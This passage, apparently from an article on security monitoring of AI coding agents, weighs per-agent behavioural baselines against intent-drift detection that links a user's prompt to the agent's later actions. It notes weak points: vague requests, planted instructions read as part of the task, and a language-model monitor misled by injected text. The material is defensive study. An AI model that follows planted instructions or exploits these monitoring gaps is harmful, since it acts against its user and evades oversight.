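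The figures are invented, but Hernández and Lo Prete give a reason to expect the same pattern in practice. They compare coding agents to people at a keyboard, since both have a very wide range of legitimate behaviour and neither can be predicted from a program's code. They consider profiling each agent promising but still unsolved. A baseline can also go out of date when the operator changes the model or a developer starts a new project. The advantage of a baseline over a long-run reputation score is that one strange session can stand out immediately, however good the agent's history is.

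A coding agent may need a baseline drawn from its current task. SentinelOne's Chris Corde told Alspach that the company's new product links a user's prompt to the actions that follow, so it can monitor for "drift from intent". If Dana asked for a list of the largest files in a project and the agent opened a tunnel, the mismatch would be suspicious even if the agent often opened tunnels for other work.

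This approach depends on knowing reliably what the user asked for. A request to make a dashboard available remotely would fit most of what Elastic saw, but a vague request to "get the site working" could cover almost any action. The monitor must also separate the user's words from planted text, or it may count the attacker's instructions as part of the task. If it uses a language model to make the comparison, the planted text could mislead that model too. Corde was promoting a product SentinelOne had unveiled the week before, and gave no detection rates to support the idea.

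Intezer, Elastic, and Hernández and Lo Prete report no experiment that compares the three policies or measures how many more hijacks a separate baseline would catch. Canale and Soulis ran a small, related workstation test, but they were checking whether a program was an agent, not whether someone had hijacked it. A direct test would mix deliberately hijacked sessions into several weeks of ordinary work, apply each policy to the same records, and count the missed hijacks and the hours analysts spent. It would need to report results for coding agents separately from those for agents with narrow jobs, since a good average could come entirely from the narrow ones.
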